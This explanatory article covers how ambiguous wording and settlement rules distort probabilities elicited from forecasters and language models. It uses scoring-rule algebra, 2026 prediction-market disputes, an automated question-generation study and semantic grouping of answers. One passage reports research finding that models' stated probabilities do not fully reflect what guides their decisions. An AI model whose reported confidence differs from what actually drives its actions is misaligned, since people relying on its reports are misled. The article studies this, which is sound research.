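# Asking AI systems for probabilities when the event is ambiguous: question wording and scoring rules

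## Events, probabilities and scoring rules

Probability elicitation means getting a forecaster to give a number between 0 and 1 for how likely an event is. Meteorologists give such probabilities for rain, and economists elicit them to find out what people believe. More recently, researchers have begun eliciting them from language models, which are programs trained to predict the next word of a text. They ask a model how likely a diagnosis is, or how likely its own answer to a factual question is to be right.

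A model's probability can be wrong because the model estimates the chance of the event badly, and most research on the accuracy of such probabilities deals with this error. It can also be wrong because the model accurately estimates the chance of something other than what the asker had in mind. This second error comes from how people word questions and score the answers, and a more knowledgeable model may still make it.

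The question "Will the singer perform at the show?" is ambiguous if she might dance without singing. Suppose the probability is 0.20 that she sings, with or without dancing, 0.50 that she only dances, and 0.30 that she does neither. In probability theory, an *event* is a set of possible outcomes, and it occurs if the actual outcome is in the set. A *reading* of the question is an event that its wording can reasonably be taken to mean. Under the strict reading, only singing counts as performing, so the probability is 0.20. Under the loose reading, dancing counts too, so the probability is 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70.

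Two forecasters can agree about what the singer is likely to do and still answer 0.20 and 0.70 because they read the question differently. More information about the singer would not remove the difference, but a *settlement rule* might. A settlement rule is the stated procedure for deciding whether a question ends as Yes, No or void (neither, so the answer earns no score). For example, the rule "Yes if she sings at least one song on stage" selects the strict reading.

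A forecaster's *credence* is their degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Their *report* is the probability they actually give. A weather forecaster with a credence of 0.6 in rain may report 0.8 to encourage people to carry umbrellas. Language models may not have credences at all. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible that they do but find the evidence inconclusive, and warn that the usual ways of measuring credences could be wrong even if the models have them.

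Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested models' reported probabilities without settling that question. They gave models simplified medical cases, asked for the probability of a condition in one conversation, and asked for a decision about the same patient in another. If the stated probability captured everything about the patient's condition that guided the decision, then adding the decision to the probability should not improve predictions of whether the patient has the condition. Adding the decision did improve predictions, though only a little for the strongest models.

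### The Brier score and the log score

A scoring rule turns a report and a result into a penalty or a reward. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted one that forecasters could not exploit. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that under the scoring systems of his day a forecaster could do better by studying the scoring than by studying the weather. Write r for the report, and let y be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The *Brier score*, in the form now usual for a single event, is

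(r − y)²

The *log score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

−ln r if the event occurs, −ln(1 − r) if it does not

Lower is better for both scores, though some authors reverse the sign and treat scores as rewards, so that higher is better. A forecaster who gives a probability of 0.20 that the singer will sing gets a Brier score of 0.64 if she sings and 0.04 if she does not. The corresponding log scores are 1.61 and 0.22. The forecasting site Good Judgement Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score, according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*.

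Both rules are *proper*: a forecaster gets the best expected score for a given event by reporting his own probability of it. They are in fact strictly proper, which means that every other report does worse. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Let q be the forecaster's credence in the event. He expects y to be 1 with probability q and 0 with probability 1 − q, so the score that he expects from a report r is

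q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = r² − 2qr + q = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on r. The term before it is a square, which is zero when r = q and positive otherwise, so honest reporting is the unique best policy. For the log score, the expected penalty is −q ln r − (1 − q) ln(1 − r). This is convex in r and has zero slope only at r = q, so honest reporting is again the unique best policy.

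Brier's own figures fit the formula. In his table of ten forecasts, it rained three times. He calculated that a forecaster who always said 0.3 would have scored 0.42, and one who always said 0.2 would have scored 0.44. His version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it is twice the modern score. Halving the two scores gives 0.21, which is 0.3 × 0.7, and 0.22, which is 0.21 + (0.2 − 0.3)².

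The Brier score and the log score can rank forecasters differently when their reports are dishonest or inaccurate. Suppose the right probability is 0.20, one forecaster reports 0.01 and another reports 0.45. The first does better on average under the Brier score (0.196 against 0.223), but the second does better under the log score (0.64 against 0.93), because the log penalty for a near-certain report that turns out wrong is heavy and has no upper limit. Waghmare and Ziegel note more generally that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. But for a single forecaster choosing a report, the same number gives the best expected score under both rules.

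### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that y is already 1 or 0. Somebody must first look at what happened at the show and decide which value to record, and the proof does not cover that step. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the technical-report version of a standard reference on the subject, specify a set of possible outcomes and a collection of events before they define a scoring rule. Brier likewise assumes classes that cover every case without overlapping. The theorem therefore concerns honesty about whichever event is scored, and it assumes that every outcome is counted once.

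Suppose the asker meant the strict reading, but the scorer goes only by the question's wording and counts dancing as performing. As above, the forecaster assigns probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30 to the three outcomes. The table gives his expected scores.

| Report | Brier, strict reading scored | Brier, loose reading scored | Log, strict reading scored | Log, loose reading scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
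| 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 1.03 | 0.61 |

If the forecast is scored on the loose reading, a forecaster who correctly answers the asker's question with 0.20 expects a Brier score of 0.46. He can lower that to 0.21 by reporting 0.70. The two readings give different scores when she only dances, which happens half the time. A report of 0.20 then scores 0.04 under the strict reading and 0.64 under the loose one.

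Everyone in this example is honest, and no one's beliefs about the singer have changed. A different scoring rule would not help, since every strictly proper rule makes 0.70 the best report once the scorer has decided to count dancing. The asker could not detect the problem from the forecaster's record either. Over many questions like this one, the scorer would mark about 70 percent as Yes, so the reports of 0.70 would match the recorded frequencies and look well calibrated, and the asker would continue to take 0.70 for the probability of a song.

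The proof also assumes that the forecaster wants a low expected score. That is a fair assumption about someone in a forecasting tournament, but Yamin and colleagues regard it as a strong one for a language model, because it is hard to offer a model a credible incentive in a prompt. The algebra does not depend on what the forecaster wants. If an event occurs with frequency q, the constant report with the lowest average score is q, which is why developers can use the same rules to train models.

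When researchers score a model's confidence in its own answers, they often define the event technically. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) applies the Brier score to the event that the model's answer agrees with a reference answer. For one set of questions, agreement means an exact string match, so a confidence of 0.9 is strictly the probability that the two strings will match. A match usually coincides with a true answer, but a correct answer in an unexpected spelling counts as a failure.

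### Three ways to get a number from a language model

Researchers get probabilities from language models mainly by asking for a number, reading off the probabilities of the model's next words, or sampling many answers and counting how often each occurs. These three methods estimate the probabilities of different events, although *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats them all as estimates of the model's confidence.

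When someone asks a language model for a probability, the number it gives is about the event the question describes, as the model interprets it. Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that asking for the number is the only theoretically sound way to get the probability of something in the world from a language model, unless developers train a separate estimator.

Small changes in the request change the event. In their tests for *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) used the common request for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". A model that reads the singer question strictly should answer "No" with probability 0.80, and one that reads it loosely should answer "Yes" with probability 0.70. The opinion about the singer is the same in both cases, and neither number can be used without its answer.

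The number a model gives may reflect more than probability. In *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2025) had models rate statements of the form "if A, then B" from 0 to 100, some for probability and some for acceptability. "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working" is very probably true if his TV generally works, but it sounds odd because socks have nothing to do with televisions. Across both kinds of rating, and after accounting for the probability of B given A, one large model (Qwen2.5-72B) rated statements about 30 points higher when A supported B than when A and B were unrelated. Another large model, Llama-3.1-70B, showed almost no such difference with the plain prompt.

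**Reading the next-word probabilities.** A language model processes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that might come next. A researcher can write "Will the singer perform at the show? Answer:" and read off the probability of "Yes". This is the probability that a text drawn from the model continues with "Yes", given that it begins with those words. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) defines the quantity as the probability that a random string from the model extends a given string by a further piece.

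Wagner and Abend use a biased coin to show how far a model's next-word probability can be from the probability of the event described. If the model imitates ordinary text, its probability for "heads" reflects how often people write "heads", which may not be how often coins land that way. If training has taught the model to give the best single answer, it should put all its probability on the likelier side, since any other policy gets fewer answers right. In the singer example, the probability of the event is 0.20 if the question is read strictly and 0.70 if it is read loosely, but an ideal answerer would give "Yes" a next-word probability of 0 on the strict reading, because "No" is the better guess, and 1 on the loose reading.

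In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) prompted a small model (Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct) to draw an outcome for a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005. The model gave "Heads" a next-word probability of 0.678. It could usually identify the distribution a prompt described, so the error did not come from misunderstanding the prompt.

The number also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and changed only the words in front of it, across five models and four sets of questions. They scored each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that long answers were not at a disadvantage. The mean score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. This difference is unsurprising because the score measures how likely the model is to write an answer after a given text, not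 how likely the answer is to be true.

A researcher can sample many answers from a model and count the share that qualify as Yes. This share estimates the probability that a new answer from the model, to the same prompt and with the same settings, would count as Yes. In an example from Keeling and Street, a model asked who directed *Fight Club* names David Fincher in 95 of 100 independent answers, and a researcher would infer a confidence of about 95 percent.

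Counting also works for commercial models whose next-word probabilities are hidden. For short answers drawn without special settings, it approximates those probabilities, so it has the same difficulty, and it adds sampling error. With 100 answers and a true share of 0.70, the standard error is about 0.05. Researchers must also decide which differently worded answers count as the same. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) therefore treats a model's responses as an indirect measurement. A researcher observes a distribution over things the model might say, and needs a further step to get a distribution over states of the world.

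Some methods mix the three. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* describes one that has the model begin to state its confidence as a decimal and reads the probabilities of the ten possible first digits after the decimal point. It then averages the midpoints of the digits' ranges (0.25 for a 2, 0.75 for a 7), weighted by those probabilities. This recovers some of the uncertainty that a single stated number leaves out. But if the model is split between the two readings of the singer question, and gives the digits 2 and 7 a probability of one half each, the average is 0.50, which is not the probability under either reading.

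## Writing a question that picks out one event

When a model's answer averages over two readings, nobody can recover the two probabilities from the average. Writing a question that only one event fits prevents this problem. Much of the practical experience with writing such questions comes from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if a stated event happens. A contract's price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. Traders have money at stake, so they look hard for gaps in the wording, and they found several in 2026.

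### Finding the readings

The writer of a question first lists the ways it could be read. For each pair of readings, he describes a scenario in which one gives Yes and the other gives No. In the singer example, she dances at a show but does not sing. He then estimates how likely the scenario is, and if it is likely enough to matter, he adds a clause that specifies the answer in that case. The added words may be ambiguous too, so he repeats the steps with the new wording until the remaining scenarios are too unlikely to matter.

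Estimating the scenario's probability puts a limit on the possible error. Let A and B be two readings. Outcomes that count as Yes under both add the same amount to both probabilities, so

P(A) − P(B) = P(A but not B) − P(B but not A)

The two probabilities therefore cannot differ by more than the probability that exactly one of A and B occurs. A scenario with a probability of 0.001 can change the answer by at most 0.001, so few askers need a clause for it. In the singer example, every show at which she sings counts under both readings, so the answers differ by the full 0.50.

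Two readings of a question can also describe different events that have the same probability. Suppose there is a 0.10 chance that she sings although the organisers have not listed her, a 0.10 chance that they list her and she sings, and a 0.10 chance that they list her and she does not sing. "Will she sing?" and "Will the organisers list her?" both have a probability of 0.20, but their answers differ at one show in five. The writer therefore estimates the probability of the scenario in which the answers differ, rather than only comparing the two probabilities.

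### What a word covers

The singer example resembles a real dispute over the Super Bowl halftime show of February 8, 2026. The prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket had taken bets on who would perform. During Bad Bunny's set, the rapper Cardi B danced on stage and mouthed the words, but had no microphone.

Kalshi's definition of "performs" included dancing, but its list of things that did not constitute a performance included "dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments". *Did Cardi B 'Perform' During The Super Bowl Halftime Show?* (2026), an article in the newsletter Event Horizon, concluded that either side could claim to have won. A post below the article argued for Yes on the grounds that the list defined the noun "performance", and Bad Bunny had plainly given one, so Cardi B only had to satisfy the definition of the verb.

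Kalshi called the rules clear. A spokesperson quoted in CBS News' *Dispute over Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo roils prediction markets* (2026) said that dancing in the background did not count, but that the broadcast did not make clear whether Cardi B was singing. On this account, the rule was clear but the answer was still unknown, because it depended on something the footage did not show. Kalshi paid out at the last traded price, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No. One trader who had expected $5,000 received $1,300 and filed a complaint with the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission for the remaining $3,700.

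Polymarket's rule was shorter and resolved to Yes if Cardi B "performs live and in person". Polymarket later added a note that taking part without singing was enough. Front Office Sports' *Cardi B Is Cautionary Tale for Prediction Markets* (2026) reported that traders complained the note appeared only after the show. Polymarket's first answer was Yes, but traders disputed it, which led to a vote. Cohen (2026), in *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B’s Super Bowl cameo*, expected the final decision on February 11. The Yes appears to have stood, since Accrue's *Will Cardi B perform during the Super Bowl LX halftime show?* lists the contract as resolved, with Yes worth 100 cents and No worth nothing.

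People traded $47.3 million on Kalshi and about $10 million on Polymarket across all the artists they could bet on. The law firm Steptoe wrongly attributes the combined $57 million to the question about Cardi B alone. According to Front Office Sports, more than $5 million of Polymarket's total concerned Cardi B, and Kalshi declined to give its figure for her.

Even a forecaster who knew in advance exactly what Cardi B would do on stage would have needed to know which exchange's question he was answering. Trading on Kalshi continued for more than half an hour after the show ended. Everyone had seen the broadcast by then, so the final price of 0.26 was largely a forecast of Kalshi's ruling rather than of her performance.

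Polymarket and Kalshi both took bets on the halftime show of the football World Cup final in July, as DeFi Rate's *Polymarket and Kalshi Open Trading on Chris Martin’s World Cup Final* (2026) reported. Robinhood, a broker that offers contracts from Kalshi and other exchanges, gives a much longer rule in *Who will perform at the FIFA World Cup final halftime show* than the one for the Super Bowl. The artist must contribute "actively and perceptibly" to the music, by singing, rapping, playing an instrument, DJ-ing or conducting. Solflare's *Who will perform at the FIFA World Cup final halftime show?* has the same wording. The word "perceptibly" deals with the problem of the silent microphone. Under Polymarket's rule for the same show, as listed by Struct, "any live appearance" qualifies. The two rules pick out different events, because an artist who only danced would clearly be a Yes under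 Polymarket's rule and a No under the one Robinhood lists.

The word "invade" caused a similar dispute in January 2026, when US special forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in Caracas. According to Quartz (2026), traders had bet more than $10.5 million on whether the United States would invade Venezuela in 2026, most of it on a January 31 deadline. Polymarket ruled that the raid did not count because the contract required an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". President Trump's statement that the United States would "run" the country was not enough by itself. The implied probability of an invasion fell below 5 percent, and some traders accused Polymarket of redefining the word after the fact.

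The clause about control narrows "invade" considerably, but it depends on intent, which nobody can observe directly. A writer following the procedure would have described a raid in which troops seize one man and leave, and said whether it counts as an invasion. The writer might also have replaced intent with an observable event, such as US troops holding a Venezuelan town for three days.

### When the event counts as happening

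A question about whether something will happen needs a deadline, and each deadline defines a different event. In *US strikes Iran by...?*, Polymarket listed the same question with 63 deadlines between January 11 and December 31, 2026. One week before the United States struck Iran on February 28, the contract for February 28 cost 0.20, the one for March 31 cost 0.63, and the one for December 31 cost 0.75. Traders thought a strike was likely, but not within the week, so someone who saw only the first price might have misjudged how likely they considered a strike overall.

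Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, call such a set of contracts a deadline ladder and read its prices together as one forecast of the date. Let π be the probability that the event happens by the last deadline, and let G be the probability that, if it does, it happens in a particular interval between deadlines. The probability of the event in that interval is πG, so if the event happens then, the log score splits exactly into two parts:

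−ln(πG) = −ln π − ln G

The term −ln π is the penalty for doubting that the event would happen, and −ln G is the penalty for misjudging when it would happen. If the event does not happen by the last deadline, the whole penalty is −ln(1 − π). The Brier score does not split exactly this way.

If we treat the three Iran contracts as the whole ladder, π is 0.75 and G for the first interval is 0.20/0.75, or about 0.27. The log score for the strike on February 28 is 1.61. Most of that, 1.32, comes from the traders misjudging the date, and the other 0.29 comes from their doubt that there would be a strike.

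Fan and colleagues applied the split to 282 ladders on geopolitical conflicts, scoring each ladder on every day for which they had enough prices. Compared with simple reference forecasts, prices carried 0.25 bits of information per ladder per day about whether the event would happen and 0.04 bits about when. (A bit is the unit of the log score when the logarithm has base 2.) Only about one eighth of the information concerned timing. The timing figure is uncertain because the ladders cover only 45 separate conflicts or storylines, and the interval around it includes zero.

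A probability for one deadline can also mislead someone who cares about another. Fan and colleagues tested prices as warnings that an event would happen within seven days. One method used the price of the contract with the first deadline at least seven days away. That contract also pays if the event happens after the seventh day but before its deadline, so its price is too high for the seven-day event. The other method calculated the seven-day probability from the whole ladder of contracts. When a value of at least 0.5 counted as a warning, the event followed 24.1 percent of the single-contract warnings and 44.5 percent of the ladder warnings. The ladder method detected fewer of the events, 18.8 percent against 43.5 percent, but had a better Brier score, 0.033 against 0.062. Both methods used the same market prices, and the improvement came from calculating a probability for the seven-day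 event itself.

Someone asking a model about an event with no set date can request probabilities for several deadlines. The probabilities should never fall as the deadline moves later, because a strike that happens by February has also happened by December. The question also needs a time zone, and a start date that rules out events from before the question was written.

### Happening and being confirmed

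On June 1, 2026, Strategy, a company known for hoarding bitcoin, disclosed that it had sold some during the previous week. Polymarket had a contract on whether Strategy would sell any bitcoin by May 31, and trading was still open because of a feature that allows it during disputes. Some traders bought Yes, which looked like a certain win. Polymarket then published a clarification that news of the sale had to appear by 11:59 p.m. New York time on May 31. A *Wall Street Journal* report republished by Mint put the loss at $3.8 million across 1,838 accounts. Hunter Guo, a student who lost money, objected that the rule was about when Strategy sold, not when the sale became public.

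Polymarket's defenders noted that the exchange had declined to consider late information before. They also argued that some bets might never finally settle if late news could count. That is a good reason to set a deadline for the evidence, but it can be later than the deadline for the sale. The wording "Strategy sells bitcoin by May 31 and discloses the sale by June 30" would have kept the plain meaning and still let the bet end on a known date.

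The difference between the two readings can grow sharply with time. Suppose that on May 20 a forecaster saw a 0.12 chance of a sale by May 31, with a third of that chance coming from sales in the final week that would become public only in June. The forecaster would answer 0.12 if a sale was enough and 0.08 if it also had to be public by May 31. On the morning of June 1, once the disclosure was out, the two probabilities were close to 1 and 0. A model that had read the news and answered 0.99 on the plain reading would have received a Brier score of 0.98 under Polymarket's settlement, almost the worst possible. Fan and colleagues note that researchers use Polymarket contracts to test language models.

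Fan and colleagues date an event by the first web report that meets the contract's rule. For the events they dated, this method reproduced 98 percent of Polymarket's settlements. The distinction between an event and its confirmation therefore usually makes no difference to the answer, which may be why writers forget it.

### Which source decides

After Maduro's capture, Kalshi opened a market on the question "Who will officially lead Venezuela on June 1?" Most traders favoured Delcy Rodríguez, the interim president. On April 15, Kalshi announced that Maduro would win if the contracts expired that day, because Venezuelan state institutions still recognised him as the constitutional president, even though he was in jail in New York. After the announcement, the price of Maduro's contracts rose sharply and the price of Rodríguez's crashed.

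The answer depended on whose recognition made a leader official, even if everyone agreed about who was running the government. A month earlier, a trader had told Kalshi that it was unclear who met the criteria. Mint reports that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission has proposed rules under which "settlement ambiguity" could be a reason to prohibit a contract. Steptoe advises exchanges to name the deciding sources before trading begins and to test the wording against surprise appearances and partial participation.

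Naming a source also changes the event slightly. If a question about measles is resolved using the number that a health agency reports, forecasters are predicting the report, so they must consider delays, corrections and changes of method at the agency as well as the disease. Naming the source is usually still worthwhile if the agency publishes the number, because people can then look up the answer.

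### An automated question writer

Researchers who test forecasting models need hundreds of questions at a time, and the forecasting company FutureSearch has automated most of the writing. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) started from 500 explanations of revenue forecasts for large US companies and 2,000 news articles. An agent (here, a language model that can search the web) turned each text into several rough questions, 14,073 in total. Another agent rewrote each one as a full question with background and a settlement rule.

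Bosse and colleagues instructed the rewriting agent to define all relevant terms, give a start date and time zone, and make sure a source would exist when the question closed. They suggested a measurable substitute for terms that are hard to define. For example, a question about war between China and Taiwan could become one about more than ten missiles within 24 hours.

Separate agents then checked the results. One of them examined ambiguity with a checklist:

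- whether the question defines its key terms
- whether every date has a year and a time zone
- whether numerical thresholds are exact ("at least 50 percent" or "more than 50 percent")
- whether a technicality could settle the question against its spirit
- whether ten people looking at the source would broadly agree on the answer

Other agents judged whether more research should improve a forecast and whether an AI agent would be able to find the answer. A question needed the top grade on all three checks. Another agent made forecasts to catch trivial questions, but it found so few that Bosse and colleagues kept them. After they removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, about one in nine of those written.

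Outside forecasters rated 149 generated questions. They accepted about 75 percent, found 17 percent trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8 percent as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

The questions closed by the end of 2025, and the system settled them in January 2026. Three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro each answered the questions, and an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 decided the 131 on which they disagreed. The system settled 436 questions as Yes and 1,058 as No, and voided 5.

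To check these settlements, an expert forecaster settled 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, spending an average of 13 minutes on each. The forecaster found four errors. The system had settled one question as Yes instead of No and another as No instead of Yes, and it had answered two of the three questions that should have been void.

Bosse and colleagues estimate from the three voids in their sample of 100 that 3.9 percent of their questions need voiding. They assume beforehand that every rate is equally likely, which turns 3 out of 100 into 4 out of 102. Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write and edit the questions, has historically voided about 8 percent. The sample is too small to establish Bosse and colleagues' conclusion that their system does better, because their 95 percent interval of 1.1 to 8.4 percent includes the Metaculus rate. It does suggest that the system is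 not much worse.

All three voids occurred because the required data was unavailable, not because the wording was unclear. In one case a US government shutdown had stopped the data's collection, and in the other two the permitted sources did not publish it. The checks on definitions therefore seem to have worked better than the checks on sources. However, a void rate doesn't capture every wording failure, because a question can settle without difficulty on an event that nobody meant.

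The settling agents voided far too few questions. If the 3.9 percent figure is right, about 58 of the 1,499 questions should have been voided, but the system voided 5. The Gemini agents alone would have voided none. Bosse and colleagues blame Gemini's tendency to accept search results without checking whether the rule permitted the source. The agents' instructions may also have contributed, because the published version requires a Yes or No answer and lets the agent mention a possible void only in a separate field for weaknesses.

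One question was whether the US Department of Transportation would list certain road-safety grants on its website between October 15 and December 31. By January, it was impossible to tell from the live page what had been there in December. Opus either identified this problem or found archived copies of the page, depending on its instructions. Gemini found a "last updated" date within the period and answered anyway.

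More capable models generally forecast the questions better. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 had 0.149 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.179. This is some evidence that forecasting the questions well takes knowledge and judgement. But Gemini 3 Pro also did most of the work of resolving the questions, so its score could have benefited if it interpreted a question in the same unusual way when forecasting and resolving it.

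### Rewriting the singer question

The rule suggested earlier, that the singer must sing at least one song on stage, excludes dancing but leaves several other scenarios open. The table adds one clause at a time, with invented probabilities that fit the original 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. The last column gives the probability of Yes after each addition.

| Clause | Scenario that it decides | Probability of the scenario | Probability of Yes |
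|---|---|---|---|
| "perform at the show" | none yet | | 0.20 or 0.70 |
| "sing" in place of "perform" | she dances without even mouthing the words | 0.44 | 0.20 or 0.26 |
| her live voice must be audible | she mouths the words to a recording | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| at least one whole song | she sings only part of a song | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| on November 14, local time | the organisers postpone the show, and she sings a whole song then | 0.03 | 0.15 |
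| evidence counts until November 30 | she sings that night, but proof appears only later | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| the organisers' recording decides | she sings that night, but the recording leaves it out | 0.01 | 0.14 |

The clause about evidence preserves the question's plain meaning, so the probability stays at 0.15. If the evidence had to appear by midnight, as in Polymarket's ruling on Strategy, the probability would fall to 0.11.

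The question now reads: "Will the singer sing at least one whole song, with her live voice audible, at the show on November 14, 2026, local time? The answer will be judged from the organisers' recording if they publish it by November 30, and otherwise from the review in a named newspaper." The newspaper review is included as a fallback because of the FutureSearch voids. A careful writer would check the wording again for cases such as a duet or a power cut in the last chorus, but these are too unlikely to change the answer much.

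### The cost of precision

Suppose the asker is a fan who wants to hear her sing. He would be happy with half a song, a postponed show, or a song that the organisers later cut from the recording. The relevant probability for him is still 0.20, but the event in the finished question has a probability of 0.14. The difference of 0.06 is the sum of the 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01 in the table.

The finished question is still much better than the original, which could produce 0.70, but some of the loss was avoidable. At each step the writer chose which way the scenario would count, and in these three cases he chose what was easiest to check. He could have let a postponed show count, though this would have required a later settlement date. A sensible last step is therefore to treat the asker's real concern as one more reading and look for scenarios in which it and the finished wording would give different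 answers.

Other question writers make the same trade on a larger scale. Under Robinhood's rule for the World Cup, an official announcement that an artist will perform is enough for Yes, and a later withdrawal does not reverse it. This allows early settlement, but the question can settle as Yes even if the artist never performs. One FutureSearch question was whether a main decision of the COP30 climate conference would contain the exact phrase "phase-out of fossil fuels". This is easy to check, but a firm commitment in other words would count as No, and a sentence rejecting a phase-out could count as Yes.

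An automated writer may drift further from the original question than a person would, because it has no stake in it. Bosse and colleagues told their rewriting agent to prefer faithfulness to the original but to put the quality criteria first, and encouraged it to move numerical thresholds towards the point of greatest uncertainty. Those instructions make sense for a test of forecasting skill, where almost any hard question will do, but would be wrong for someone who needs the original question answered.

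### Asking for a probability on each reading

The asker can also leave the wording open and request a separate probability for each reading. In the singer example, a model would give 0.20 for the strict reading and 0.70 for the loose one, and the asker could use whichever he needed. If the two numbers were nearly the same, he would know that the ambiguity hardly mattered.

Each scenario that could count as either Yes or No doubles the number of possible readings, so the five in the table, leaving aside the date of the proof, make 32. It is simpler to ask for the probabilities of outcomes that do not overlap. The probability is 0.30 that she neither sings nor dances, 0.44 that she dances without mouthing the words, 0.06 that she mouths them to a recording, 0.02 that she sings only part of a song, 0.03 that she sings a whole song at a postponed show, 0.01 that she sings on the night but not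 on the recording, and 0.14 that she meets every condition. These seven numbers sum to 1, and the asker can add up the relevant ones to get the probability of Yes under any of the 32 readings. The same approach would have given one usable forecast for both Cardi B markets.

Scoring such a forecast takes more work because someone must define each of the seven outcomes, choose a source for each, and establish which one occurred. The list may also omit a possibility, such as a hologram of the singer. Small probabilities are hard to estimate, so a forecaster may only be guessing when choosing between 0.01 and 0.03.

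Averaging the probabilities for the two readings brings back the original difficulty. If a settler is equally likely to choose the strict and the loose reading, whatever happens at the show, the probability that he will declare Yes is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.45. This number suits a trader who will be paid according to that declaration, but the separate probabilities are more useful to the fan deciding whether to buy a ticket, because the average mixes what the singer plans to do with how the settler reads the question. A developer who needs one recorded answer per question, for a test or for training, will usually have to fix the wording in advance.

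## Deciding which answers count as the same

A yes-or-no question has only two possible answers, but a model that answers "When did the war end?" in its own words could write almost anything. The probability of an answer then has no definite meaning until somebody decides which texts count as the same answer. "1945" and "It ended in 1945" clearly count as the same, but whether "1945" and "September 1945" do depends on what the asker wants to know.

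### The grouping function

A *grouping function* is a rule that sorts differently worded answers into classes treated as the same answer. Call the rule B. If p(z | x) is the probability that the model writes the text z in reply to the question x, the probability of a class k is the sum over all the wordings in it:

P(k) = Σ p(z | x), taken over every text z that B puts in class k

A class of answers that count as the same is an event whose outcomes are texts, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those texts. Nobody can list every wording, so researchers usually estimate the sum from the share of sampled answers that fall in the class.

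Suppose a researcher asks a model ten times when the Second World War ended. It answers "1945" four times, "September 1945" three times, "May 1945" twice and "1946" once. If the researcher groups the answers by year, 1945 has a share of 0.9. If they group by month, September 1945 has 0.3 and May 1945 has 0.2, but the other five answers name no month. "1946" is a different answer under any grouping, but the four "1945" answers could be grouped with September, with May, or separately. The table shows the results of several reasonable ways to group the answers. The last column is the Brier score for the top class if the reference answer is September 1945.

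| Grouping | Top class | Share | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By year | 1945 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| By month, with "1945" as a separate class | "1945", no month | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| By month, leaving out answers without a month | September 1945 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| By month, dividing the four "1945" answers 3 to 2 between September and May | September 1945 | 0.54 | 0.21 |

The ten answers are the same in every row, but the model's confidence ranges from 0.4 to 0.9, and its top answer counts as wrong in the second row.

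The question is also ambiguous in the way the singer question was, because the war ended in Europe in May and formally ended with Japan in September. Even if a model has learned both dates, its answers could vary simply because it interprets the question in different ways. Grouping answers by year hides that variation, and grouping them by month makes it look like ignorance of the date.

Many researchers summarise the classes with *semantic entropy*, the probability-weighted average of −ln P(k) over the classes. It is zero when every answer falls in one class. For the ten answers it is 0.33 if the researcher groups by year and 1.28 if all four wordings are separate classes. A small sample tends to miss rare classes, which makes the model look more certain than it is. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that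 entropy estimated from ten samples, a typical number, was too low on average. One correction they discuss estimates the number of classes as cn/(n − f), where c is the number of classes seen, n the number of samples, and f the number of classes seen only once. With four classes, ten answers and one class seen once, the estimate is 4.4.

### Calibration relative to a grouping

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended calibration (the match between probabilities and recorded frequencies) to open-ended answers by including the grouping function in the definition. For each question, they take the most probable class as the model's answer and its probability as the model's confidence. They then sort the reference answer with the same grouping function. The model is *B-confidence-calibrated* if, at every level of confidence c,

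P(reference answer is in the top class | confidence = c) = c

Developers train a *base model* only to predict text, one token at a time, so it is not obvious why its probabilities for whole classes of answers should be accurate. The explanation that Nakkiran and colleagues propose starts from the training penalty, which is the log score. Summed over the tokens of an answer z in class k, the penalty is −ln p(z | x), and it splits into two parts:

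−ln p(z | x) = −ln P(k) − ln p(z | x, k)

The first part is the log score for the class, so a model with inaccurate class probabilities has a higher training penalty than it would with accurate ones. The second part concerns only the choice of wording within the class.

Suppose a model gives its top class a probability of 0.70 on many questions but is right on only 60 percent of them. Multiplying the probability of every text in the top class by 6/7, and of every other text by 4/3, would bring the confidence down to 0.60 and lower the average penalty by about 0.023. Training would probably have made such a simple adjustment already.

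The full argument has three steps, and Nakkiran and colleagues proved only the first:

- **Calibration and the penalty.** A model is perfectly B-confidence-calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its average penalty. The proof works for any grouping function, and a further theorem covers models that are only approximately calibrated.
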